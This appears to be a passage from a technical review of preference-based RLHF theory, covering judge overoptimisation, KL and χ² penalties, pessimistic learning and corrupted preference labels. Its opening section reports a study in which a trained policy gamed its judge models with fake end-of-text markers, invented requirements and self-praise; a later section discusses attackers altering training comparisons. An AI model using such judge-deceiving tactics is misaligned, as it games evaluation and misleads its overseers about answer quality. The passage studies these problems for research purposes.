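The most direct evidence comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the true judge and trained smaller judges based on Qwen3-8B on its labels. The labelled answers came from a pool of other models. On held-out pairs from the same source, a pairwise judge that answers immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time, and one that reasons first agreed 94.8%.

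Liu and colleagues then trained a policy, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, against each of these judges. The reward was the share of wins, as in the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. To track progress, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The policy trained against the judge without reasoning scored well with that judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b. The 90% agreement on ordinary pairs did not hold for the policy's answers.

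Liu and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy on the new answers, but the win rates they report give a lower bound on its average error there. If a judge predicts that a policy beats GPT-4o 90% of the time and the true figure is 30%, the judge's average error on those comparisons is at least 0.6, because an average of differences can't exceed the average of their absolute values.

Their larger experiments used judges that score each answer from 0 to 9, so the results apply only to scalar reward models. Policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b rated them poorly. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Held-out agreement poorly predicted which judges would fail. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning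 did (0.88 against 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only training against the smaller judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

The pairwise judge with reasoning also produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b preferred, but the policy had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. Its answers contained false end-of-text markers, made-up requirements that the answers then met, and repeated claims about their own quality. The same tactics also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3 model.

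Whether this counts as a success depends on whose preferences P* represents. If P* represents the preferences of gpt-oss-120b, the judge with reasoning was accurate enough for the policy to win. If it represents the preferences of people who want their questions answered, gpt-oss-120b was itself a flawed model of P*, and the policy exploited those flaws when it was optimised against a copy of gpt-oss-120b.

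These experiments don't separate thin data from selection, because the policy's tricks were unusual in the data and overrated by the judge. One way to isolate selection is to evaluate the policy with a second model trained on separate labels. Any error due to chance in the first set of labels should then disappear, but errors that both models share will remain, as they did with GPT-4.1. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) similarly concludes that neither high accuracy, nor good calibration, nor a separately trained evaluation model is enough to rule out false gains in data-driven decisions, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

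## Does a penalty for leaving the reference policy rescue the bound?

A penalty for leaving the reference policy protects the learned winner from the model's errors, but only against rival policies that also stay near the reference. The guarantee weakens for more distant rivals, even if the learned model is perfect. The form of the penalty also matters. At a strength of 0.1, the usual KL penalty lets the winner make a response up to 22,000 times more common than it is under π_ref, while a χ² penalty allows at most 11 times.

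### The penalised game

Let D(π) be the KL divergence of a policy π from π_ref, averaged over prompts. The penalised game replaces the win rate P(π ≻ π′) with

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·D(π) + τ·D(π′).

Each player still tries to win, but its payoff falls by τ for every nat of KL divergence from π_ref. Ye and colleagues justify the penalty partly by arguing that a fitted preference model is accurate only near its training data. Since J(π, π′) + J(π′, π) = 1, the best guaranteed payoff is still one half. The penalized game has exactly one minimax winner, while the original game can have several.

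To find it, fix a prompt and an opponent π′. The best reply maximises the average of P(y ≻ π′) − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The solution multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ) and then rescales. The winner is the best reply to itself, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) over responses drawn from π_ref.

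Because π appears on both sides of the formula, solvers approximate it in steps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, applied the formula repeatedly in a simulation with six responses, and the iteration converged. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, point out that jumping to the best reply each time can be unstable. Their method also penalises moving away from the previous policy at each step. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the winner, so there is no need to average the policies over training.

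Suppose judges prefer a to b 80% of the time, but π_ref plays a only 10% of the time. Then a beats any mixture of a and b 30 percentage points more often than b does. With τ = 0.1, the formula therefore multiplies the odds of playing a rather than b by e³, raising them from 1:9 to about 2.2:1. The penalised winner plays a about 69% of the time and loses 59% of comparisons with a policy that always plays a. This loss comes entirely from the penalty, because the calculation uses the true probabilities.

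### How far the winner can move

In the formula for the winner, P(y ≻ π) lies between 0 and 1, so both exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) and its average Z lie between 1 and e^(1/τ). Hence

e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/τ).

Wu and colleagues build their analysis on this bound. It ensures that the winner can't play a response that π_ref never produces and that the coverage coefficient is finite, though the coefficient can still be enormous. At τ = 0.1, the largest ratio is about 22,000, and the change-of-measure bound on the average error becomes 22,000·ε₂. Ye and colleagues cite a training run in which the average density ratio exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The winner of a penalised preference game can reach a ratio that high only if τ is at most 0.04.

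Huang and colleagues add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, both with strength β. Let ρ be the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). At the best reply to π′,

P(y ≻ π′) = β·(ρ + log ρ) + a constant.

At least one response has ρ ≤ 1, which makes its ρ + log ρ at most 1. The win rates on the left differ by at most 1 between responses, so ρ + log ρ is at most 1 + 1/β for every response, and so is ρ. With β = 0.1, ρ is at most 11. The error bound is then 11·ε₂, so ε₂ can be about 2,000 times as large as under the KL penalty for the same guarantee.

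The earlier example of the rare response z shows the difference. This response has probability 0.001 under π_ref and always loses, but the model predicts that it always wins. Suppose all the other responses tie with one another.

| Penalty strength | Largest ratio, KL | Share of z, KL | Largest ratio, χ² plus KL | Share of z, χ² plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 12.9% | 11 | 0.4% |
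| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 95.7% | 21 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | nearly 100% | 101 | 4.7% |

Against a policy that never plays z, the learned winner's true win rate is half the share of its answers that are not z. This win rate is 43.5% with a KL penalty of 0.1, but only 2.2% with one of 0.05. With the χ² penalty, it stays above 47% at all three strengths.

At τ = 0.1, z becomes 129 times as common, far below the KL bound of 22,000. Larger ratios arise when the model predicts that each rarer response beats the more common ones. Suppose it predicts that a response with probability 0.026 always beats the common ones, and that an extremely rare response always beats all of them. The winner then plays the 0.026 response about 80% of the time, and the rarest response becomes roughly 1,700 times as common as before.

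Both penalties reduce how often the winner plays z, whether or not the model is right about z. If judges really preferred z to everything else, a policy that always plays z would beat the KL-penalised winner 93.5% of the time at a strength of 0.1, and the χ²-penalised winner 99.8% of the time.

### What the guarantee becomes

Write π̂_τ for the winner of the KL-penalised game under P̂. Its predicted payoff against any comparator π′ is at least one half. Rearranging the payoff and replacing the predicted win rate with the true one gives

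P*(π̂_τ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ + τ·D(π̂_τ) − τ·D(π′) − error.

As before, the error is the average amount by which P̂ overestimates π̂_τ against π′, so it is at most ε∞.

The guaranteed win rate against π_ref itself, which has a distance of zero, is above one half before subtracting the error. If π̂_τ is 2 nats from π_ref and τ is 0.1, it beats π_ref at least 70% of the time, minus the error. It also wins at least half the time, minus the error, against any policy no farther from π_ref than it is, so the penalised winner is a minimax winner among those policies, up to that error.

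Farther away, the comparator's distance lowers the guarantee:

| Comparator | Distance D(π′) in nats | Reduction at τ = 0.1 | Reduction at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π_ref restricted to half of its answers by probability | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Best-of-16 | up to 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| π_ref restricted to answers with total probability 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| The 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation policy of Gao and colleagues | 29 | 2.9 | 0.29 |

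The winner's own distance offsets part of this reduction. The offset, τ·D(π̂_τ), is at most one half because no predicted win rate against π_ref can exceed 1. Even with a perfect model, the guarantee is therefore empty for every comparator more than 1/τ nats from π_ref, which is 10 nats at τ = 0.1.

A comparator's distance from π_ref depends on how narrow its range of answers is. If the exact wording of a long answer has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under π_ref, a comparator that always returns that wording is 100 nats away. The earlier policy, which keeps only a group of paraphrases with a combined probability of 0.05, is about 3 nats away. The penalised guarantee is therefore more informative about kinds of answers than about particular wordings.

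Ye et al. and Zhang et al. both note that the winner keeps the usual guarantee of a win rate of at least one half when the KL terms are negligible. That condition conflicts with the penalty's purpose, which is to keep the policy close to the reference. To keep the reduction in the guarantee below 0.05 against a comparator 29 nats from the reference, τ must be at most 0.0017, and the density ratio between the winner and the reference can then be as large as e⁵⁸⁰.

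### Why the loss can shrink with the square of the error

Under a uniform error bound, the penalty does have a clear advantage. Let π̃ be the best reply to π̂_τ under the true preferences, and define its gain as J*(π̃, π̂_τ) − ½, where J* is the penalised payoff under P*. The gain is zero if π̂_τ is the true penalised winner. In general,

gain ≤ ε∞²/(2τ).

With ε∞ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the gain is at most 0.0125.

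The proof starts from the fact that, under a KL penalty, a player who uses a policy π instead of the best reply π̃ loses exactly τ·KL(π‖π̃). Since π̂_τ has a payoff of one half against itself, the gain equals τ·KL(π̂_τ‖π̃).

Both policies follow the same formula, π̂_τ with P̂ and π̃ with P*, and both are replies to π̂_τ. Dividing one by the other shows that π̃(y) is proportional to π̂_τ(y)·exp(−Δ(y)/τ), where

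Δ(y) = P̂(y ≻ π̂_τ) − P*(y ≻ π̂_τ).

The average of Δ over responses from π̂_τ is zero, because a policy ties with itself under both P̂ and P*. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of the average of exp(−Δ/τ). By Hoeffding's lemma, if a random quantity has mean zero and stays between −c and c, the logarithm of the average of its exponential is at most c²/2. Here c = ε∞/τ, so the divergence is at most ε∞²/(2τ²), and multiplying by τ gives the bound.

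The square appears because the penalised winner changes smoothly with the model. Suppose a and b truly tie, π_ref plays each half the time, and the model predicts that a beats b 55% of the time. Without a penalty, the learned winner would always play a. With τ = 0.1, it plays a 62% of the time, and the gain is about 0.003, a quarter of the bound.

The earlier linear argument also applies to the penalised game, so the gain never exceeds ε∞. The quadratic bound improves on this only if ε∞ is less than 2τ. At τ = 0.01 and ε∞ = 0.05, the quadratic bound is 0.125, which is worse than the linear bound of 0.05.

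### Why this doesn't bound the raw win rate

The gain subtracts the penalty for the rival's distance from π_ref, but judges who compare answers don't consider that distance. In the example with a and b at 80%, the penalised winner has a gain of zero, yet a still beats it 59% of the time.

By antisymmetry, the quadratic bound can replace the error term in the guarantee:

P*(π̂_τ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ + τ·D(π̂_τ) − τ·D(π′) − ε∞²/(2τ).

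For comparators no farther from π_ref than the winner, this improves on the linear bound whenever ε∞ is less than 2τ. For comparators farther away, a smaller τ reduces the penalty for distance but increases the last term. If we ignore the winner's own distance, the best τ for a comparator at distance D is ε∞/√(2D), which gives a total loss of ε∞·√(2D).

This exceeds ε∞ once D is more than half a nat. Against best-of-16, with ε∞ = 0.05, the total is 0.096, about twice the loss that the uniform bound allows without a penalty. If a developer knows that every pairwise probability is nearly right and cares only about raw win rates against all comparators, these bounds give no reason to add a penalty. The case for a penalty has to depend on errors that are small on average but may be large for some pairs.

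### What happens with average errors

The same proof works with the average error ε₂, at a price. In the Hoeffding step, ε∞² stands in for the variance of Δ under policies between π̂_τ and π̃. All of these policies have density ratios of at most e^(1/τ). If the data consist of independent draws from π_ref, the variance is at most e^(2/τ)·ε₂², with one factor of e^(1/τ) for each response in a pair. Hence

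gain ≤ e^(2/τ)·ε₂²/(2τ).

At τ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the gain is at most 0.009. At τ = 0.1, ε₂ would have to be about 0.0000045 to keep the gain below 0.05.

Wu and colleagues turn a bound of this kind into a number of comparisons. They call their method greedy because it solves the game for the fitted model as it stands, with no allowance for uncertainty. Their Theorem 3 says that the gain is at most g, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

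(8/τ) · (e^(2/τ) + (4/τ²)·e^(8/τ)) · C · log(N/δ) / g.

N is the number of candidate models, one of which must be P*. C measures how well the data cover pairs drawn from π_ref, and equals 1 if the data come from π_ref. Halving g doubles the requirement, whereas the earlier analysis by Ye and colleagues implied it would quadruple. Wu and colleagues describe this as the first offline result of its kind for general preferences. The result needs the data to cover only π_ref, because every possible winner has a bounded density ratio to π_ref.

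The constants offset much of this improvement when τ is small. The table assumes a million candidate models, 95% confidence, data from π_ref and g = 0.05.

| τ | Largest density ratio | Comparisons in Theorem 3 | Comparisons using antisymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 32 million | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 73,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹² |

The last column combines the bound above with Wu and colleagues' estimate that ε₂² is at most 4·log(N/δ) divided by the number of comparisons. Its numbers are smaller because antisymmetry makes the winner's loss against its strongest rival equal to that rival's gain. Wu and colleagues also have to bound how much the strongest rival changes when P̂ replaces P*, which produces the factor e^(8/τ).

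They also study a learner that collects new labels as it trains, and show that its total loss over T rounds grows only with log T. The theorem states a factor of e^(1/τ), but the proof in the appendix gives roughly e^(9/τ). Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether such factors are fundamental.

For fixed data from π_ref, some exponential growth in 1/τ is unavoidable. Consider a response that π_ref produces with probability e^(−1/(2τ)) and that either always beats the other responses or always loses to them. The penalised winner plays it about half the time in the first case and almost never in the second. With far fewer than e^(1/(2τ)) comparisons (72 billion at τ = 0.02), the data probably don't contain the response, so no method can tell which case holds.

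### What experiments show about the two penalties

Huang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of the two penalties, which they tested under the Bradley-Terry model rather than in a preference game. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, treats β·log(π/π_ref) as a response's score and fits the policy directly to labelled comparisons, which amounts to maximising a learned score with a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds the χ² penalty by using β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) as the score instead.

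Their theoretical example extends the case in which n comparisons may miss both a good and a bad response, each of which π_ref plays with probability 1/(2n). Half the time, π_ref plays a safe response whose score is halfway between the two. If n is 10,000 and the fitted scores swap the good and bad responses, then at β = 0.05 the DPO policy plays the bad response 69% of the time. The χPO policy plays it 0.05% of the time and nearly always plays the safe one. Doubling β would reduce DPO's rate to 1.5%. A KL penalty can therefore work in this example, but a modest error in choosing its strength can make the policy play the bad response most of the time.

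The experiment shows a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates and standard errors over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
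| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. Both methods did best at that setting, so the experiment doesn't show that χPO reaches a higher peak. It does show that χPO degrades much less when the penalty is weak or training runs long, although its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by more than eight points between one epoch and four. The same β also doesn't mean the same overall penalty strength, because χPO applies a χ² penalty on top of the KL penalty, and its policies stayed closer to π_ref.

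Huang and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and the model is tiny by current standards. Wu and colleagues' later simulations did include general preferences. Their greedy method, which used only a KL penalty, learned about as fast as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses, though its cumulative loss was slightly higher. But they set τ to 1, which allows a density ratio of at most 2.7. If half of π_ref's answers always beat the other half, the winner under this penalty beats π_ref only 56% of the time. The simulations therefore don't test the weak penalties at which DPO collapsed.

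## Can pessimism about unseen comparisons restore a guarantee from fixed data?

Pessimism can restore a guarantee from fixed data, but it restores the full guarantee of a minimax winner only if the data include comparisons between that winner and every rival. When some responses never appear in the data, a developer has to choose between a weak guarantee against all rivals and a stronger one against only the rivals whose responses do appear.

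A pessimistic learner judges each policy by the worst result consistent with the data, rather than by the best-fitting model. This approach is well established for problems in which each response has a score. Suppose one response has an estimated score of 0.70 with an error of at most 0.05, and another has 0.75 with an error of at most 0.25. Their lowest possible scores are 0.65 and 0.50, so a pessimistic learner picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that this rule lets a learner compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. In a preference game, a policy's win rate also depends on its opponent, and the data may contain little about that opponent.

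### The pessimistic winner

Ye and colleagues fit P̂ and then form a confidence set around it. The set contains every candidate model whose squared differences from P̂ sum to at most log(|𝒫|/δ) over the comparisons in the data. If P* is one of the candidates, the set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a million candidates and 95% confidence, the limit is 16.8. A model in the set can differ from P̂ by up to 0.10 on a pair with 1,700 labels. On a pair with 16 labels or fewer, it can assign any probability.

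Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the pessimistic winner is the policy that achieves the maximum in

max over π of min over π′ and P of P(π ≻ π′),

where P ranges over the confidence set. The opponent thus picks both a policy and the model that decides the comparisons.

Pessimism solves the earlier problem in which a ties with b and c, the data contain no comparisons of b with c, and the winner of the fitted game may be b even if b always loses to c. The confidence set contains one model in which c always beats b and another in which b always beats c, so b and c each have a worst-case win rate of zero. The pessimistic winner therefore plays a, which wins half the time under every model.

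Pessimism also gives the developer a number to report, which is the pessimistic winner's worst predicted win rate. As long as the set contains P*, the pessimistic winner's true win rate against any policy is at least that high. This number can be lower than one half, unlike the worst predicted win rate of an ordinary learned winner.

### What Ye and colleagues guarantee

Ye and colleagues play the game with a KL penalty of strength τ, so their theorem concerns the penalised payoff J* rather than the raw win rate. Let π̂_p be the pessimistic winner and n the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π′,

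J*(π̂_p, π′) ≥ ½ − 4β·√(C/n).

The factor β is √(2·log(|𝒫|/δ)), which is 5.8 for a million candidate models and 95% confidence. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

C is the coverage coefficient of Ye and colleagues described earlier, applied here to the pairs that the true winner π* and an opponent produce. It now takes the worst case over opponents as well as candidate models.

The proof compares the pessimistic winner with π*. Write W(π) for the lowest payoff of π over all opponents and all models in the confidence set. Then

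J*(π̂_p, π′) ≥ W(π̂_p) ≥ W(π*) ≥ ½ − 4β·√(C/n).

The first inequality holds because P* is in the set, and the second because π̂_p maximises W. The third holds because π*'s true payoff is at least one half against every opponent, so W(π*) can fall below one half only if the models in the set disagree about π*'s payoffs.

The bound doesn't depend on the coverage of π̂_p itself. In the earlier bound for an ordinary learned winner, the coverage coefficient depended on how far the learned winner had moved from the data. Here, moving to badly covered responses lowers a policy's W, so the maximisation selects such a policy only if it still does at least as well as π* in the worst case.

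The theorem requires about 215,000 comparisons to guarantee a loss below 0.05 when C = 1, and 21.5 million when C = 100. With the 93,000 training comparisons in the summarisation dataset, the loss could be as high as 0.076 even if C = 1 and there are only a million candidate models.

C has to account for every opponent, so a small C is a form of unilateral coverage. Ye and colleagues doubt that this coverage holds for language models and conclude that learning the optimal policy from a fixed dataset is unlikely. They tested only their method for collecting new comparisons, not the one for fixed data.

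Ye and colleagues' second pessimistic method subtracts from each predicted win probability an amount that grows with the candidate models' disagreement about that pair of responses, so it needs no minimisation over models. The bound improves by τ·KL(π*‖π̂), where π̂ is the policy the method returns, but the coverage coefficient is at least as large as the first method's because it takes the worst model separately for each prompt. They consider the confidence-set method more widely applicable and the subtraction easier to approximate.

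### Why the pessimistic winner plays a response nobody has compared

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, give an example in which C is infinite, with three responses and no KL penalty. The data establish that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparison involving y₃, so the confidence set allows any win probability for y₃ against each of the other two.

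Suppose a policy plays y₁ with probability w₁ and y₃ with probability w₃. If y₃ always loses to y₁ and the opponent always plays y₁, the policy's win rate is at most w₁/2, because y₂ and y₃ add no wins. If instead y₃ beats everything else and the opponent always plays y₃, the win rate is w₃/2. Since w₁ and w₃ add up to at most 1, the smaller of these two win rates is at most 1/4. The pessimistic winner reaches 1/4 by playing y₁ and y₃ half the time each.

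So pessimism puts half of the policy's weight on y₃, a response the data contain no information about. With scores, a pessimistic policy avoids an unseen response because its worst-case score is low. In a preference game, the opponent can also play y₃, and the only response certain not to lose to y₃ is y₃ itself, which ties.

The price depends on how good y₃ really is. If y₁ truly beats y₃ with probability γ, then a policy that always plays y₁ beats the pessimistic winner with probability

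½ × ½ + ½ × γ = ¼ + γ/2.

If a tie counts as half a win, y₁'s win probability against the pessimistic winner is 3/4 when y₁ always beats y₃. Gupta and colleagues give this probability as ½ + γ/2, which would be 1 in that case. That can't be right, because the pessimistic winner plays y₁ half the time, which produces a tie. Their expression is correct if γ is y₁'s win probability against y₃ minus one half.

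They also say that the pessimistic winner can lose to a well-covered policy by an arbitrary amount. With one unseen response, its win rate against y₁ can't fall below 25%, but more unseen responses lower this bound. If there are m of them, all uncompared with anything, then by the same argument the policy gives y₁ and each unseen response a weight of 1/(m + 1). For m = 99, it plays y₁ only 1% of the time and guarantees a win rate of 0.5%. If the unseen responses always lose to y₁, its true win rate against y₁ is also 0.5%.

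A KL penalty removes some of these opponents. Ye and colleagues consider only policies whose responses π_ref can produce, which rules out y₃ if π_ref supplied the data. The penalty also weakens opponents that rely on one very rare response, but an opponent that samples from a large group of unseen answers is penalized only for how rare the group is as a whole. Most long answers that π_ref can produce are absent from any finite dataset, so such groups can be common.

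### Restricting the opponents

Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to limit the opponent to covered policies. In the example, the opponent may then play only y₁ and y₂. The restricted pessimistic winner always plays y₁, which guarantees at least a tie against this opponent.

With many responses, they define coverage through the models in the confidence set. A set of policies is covered if, for any two of its policies and any two of the models, the models' mean squared difference on the pairs those policies produce is at most C times their mean squared difference on the data. Both responses in the data are drawn independently from one data policy, so all policies whose density ratio to the data policy is at most √C form a covered set. With C = 4, this set includes best-of-2 sampling from the data policy.

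Let ε be the largest average difference, over the data distribution, between any two models in the confidence set. Their Lemma 3.2 says that the restricted winner π̂_r satisfies

P*(π̂_r ≻ π′) ≥ ½ − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π′. The proof follows the same three steps as before, with the true minimax winner among the covered policies in place of π*. This policy truly wins at least half the time against every covered opponent, and the mean squared difference between P* and any other model on its comparisons is at most C times that on the data. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its worst-case win rate is at least one half minus √C times the root mean square difference on the data. The last step is to bound that root mean square by ε.

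The appendix does this with the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. The squared Hellinger distance is at most the total variation distance, so its average is at most ε, and the root of that average is at most √ε. The square root in the lemma must therefore cover both C and ε. At C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 2√0.04 = 0.40, and the guaranteed win rate is only 10%. If the root covered C alone, the guaranteed win rate would be 46%.

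The factor of 2 is unnecessary. A difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so its square is no larger than the difference, and the mean squared difference is at most ε. The loss is therefore at most √(Cε), which is 0.20 here, so the guaranteed win rate is 30%.

For policies with density ratios of at most √C, the bound can be linear in ε, because any pair of responses arises at most C times as often between two such policies as in the data. If these are the allowed opponents, the loss is at most Cε = 0.04, and the guarantee is 46%. The square root allows for cases where a small average difference includes a few large ones, and where the covered policies are more general than this density-ratio condition permits.

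The restricted guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues because it is weaker than the guarantee they rule out. In their four-response example, the data contain only a and b, which tie, so any mixture of the two satisfies the restricted guarantee perfectly. A policy that plays b may still lose every comparison with d, and there is no way to tell from the data.

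### A χ² penalty as a form of pessimism

Huang and colleagues' method, Iterative χPO, fits a single preference model by least squares instead of using a confidence set. The policy then plays against itself under that model, with a χ² penalty for moving away from π_ref. Their Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap by the sum of two terms. The first is a statistical error that grows with a coverage level, and the second is how much the strongest rival gains over the best rival within that coverage level. The bound holds for every level, so the level with the smallest sum gives the tightest bound.

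A short calculation shows why a χ² penalty leads to such a trade-off. Suppose the data consist of independent draws from π_ref for a single prompt, and let C(π) be the coverage factor defined earlier, the average density ratio of π to π_ref over responses from π. Consider the game with payoff

P̂(π ≻ π′) − (β/2)·C(π) + (β/2)·C(π′),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Its winner π̂ has a payoff of at least one half against any π′. By the earlier change of measure, replacing P̂ with P* costs at most √(C(π̂)·C(π′))·ε₂, so

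P*(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ + (β/2)·C(π̂) − (β/2)·C(π′) − √(C(π̂)·C(π′))·ε₂.

The last term is at most (β/2)·C(π̂) + C(π′)·ε₂²/(2β), because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The factor C(π̂) then cancels. Setting β = ε₂ leaves

P*(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ − C(π′)·ε₂.

The guarantee thus depends only on how well the data cover the rival, however far the winner has moved. If the rival's factor is 5 and ε₂ = 0.01, the winner is guaranteed to win at least 45% of the time. The earlier coverage bound gives the same figure if the learned winner's factor is also 5, but a lower one if that factor is larger.

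A bound that holds for all rivals must add the gap between how often the strongest possible rival beats π̂ and how often a well-covered rival does. Suppose a rival with a factor of 5 comes within 0.04 of the strongest. The shortfall is then at most 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. If another rival, with a factor of 20, comes within 0.01, its bound is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, so the first bound is tighter. In Gupta and colleagues' example, if y₃ always beats y₁, then no covered rival comes within 0.5 of the strongest, and the bound on all rivals is vacuous.

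This kind of pessimism uses distance from π_ref as a substitute for uncertainty. That works when π_ref supplied the data, but if the data came from somewhere else, a response that is common under π_ref can have few labels. Rashidinejad and Tian give an example in which a poor response wins its only comparison by luck, and they include χPO among the methods that fail in it. They conclude that staying close to the initial model isn't always pessimistic enough.

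Others have tried to do without pessimism, as Wu and colleagues did with their greedy method. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) also study learning from fixed data in KL-penalised games.

### What corrupted labels cost

So far, every label has been drawn from P*. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker inspect the whole dataset and change a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. The games can have several agents and many rounds. Each agent's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are linear in known features, so the results don't cover cyclic preferences.

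Their methods fit the scores with a version of maximum likelihood that resists corrupted data, build a confidence set around the fit, and choose a policy with a small estimated gap. The gap is the total amount the agents could gain by each changing strategy alone. How fast it grows with corruption depends on coverage:

| What the clean data cover | Growth of the gap with ε | At 1% corruption | At 0.01% corruption |
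|---|---|---|---|
| All directions in the feature space | Almost linear in ε | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| An equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out potentially large factors that depend on coverage and on the number of agents, rounds and features. A separate term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the corruption term doesn't, because the attacker controls a fixed fraction of them.

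In a preference game without any structure, a little corruption can erase the evidence about a pair with poor coverage. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 pit the true winner against a particular rival, and judges prefer the winner 80% of the time. An attacker who can change 1% of the data can turn all 800 of the winner's wins into losses. Ten times as much data doesn't help if the attacker can still change 1% of it. A cautious developer who suspects 1% corruption would have to allow any probability for this pair, just as if it were missing from the data. Corruption therefore brings back the problem of y₃ for every pair that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the comparisons.

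The first two algorithms of Nika and colleagues take too long to run in general. Their third keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. It finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their moves and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore the coordination. This is enough in a two-player preference game, because each player's part of an exact coarse correlated equilibrium is a minimax winner.

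### What each method promises, and against whom

In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, suppose the data policy plays y₁ and y₂ half the time each, and there are enough labels to know that y₁ always beats y₂. The last two columns give the win rate each method guarantees, whatever the truth about y₃ is.

| Method | Policy | Against y₁ | Against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the fitted model | Depends on the model's guess about y₃ | 0% if it plays y₃ | 0% if it plays y₁ |
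| Pessimistic winner, no penalty | y₁ and y₃, half the time each | 25% | 25% |
| Restricted winner of Gupta and colleagues | y₁ | 50% | 0% |
| Winner with a weak χ² penalty | y₁ almost always | almost 50% | 0% |

The pessimistic winner has the best guarantee against all three responses, and no method can improve on its 25% without data on y₃. But it is a poor choice if y₃ stands for the many answers that π_ref rarely or never produces because they are bad. A developer who expects unseen answers to be mostly worse than seen ones would prefer the restricted winner. Its guarantee covers the data policy and moderate improvements on it, which is often what a developer needs to know before replacing an existing model.

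If unseen answers may be much better, the restriction hides the problem. A rival company's model could produce such answers, and the restricted guarantee would not bound how often judges prefer them.

### Experiments with language models

No one can search over every opponent and preference model for a language model, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the restricted game with an algorithm, P3O, that trains two networks against each other. The policy learns to beat a moving average of its earlier versions, while the preference model learns to predict that the policy loses and is penalized if its predictions on the data depart from P̂. A variant, PRPO, uses a Bradley-Terry score instead of a general preference model.

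The lemma's guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximation, for two reasons. P3O maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, so a high value of the bound doesn't ensure a high value of the objective. It also replaces the restriction on opponents with an extra penalty for moving away from the data policy, and the researchers set that penalty's weight to zero in their language-model experiments because the data policy and π_ref were similar. These experiments therefore test pessimism about the preference model but not the restriction on opponents, which the guarantee depends on.

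They tested the restriction only in a simulation with three responses and 500 comparisons, small enough to solve the game by grid search. The restricted winner did well when the rarely sampled response was poor, especially when it was almost absent from the data. When that response was good, a method without pessimism could do better with even a little data. The simulation favoured the pessimistic methods by using the true preferences to choose the smallest confidence set that contained those preferences.

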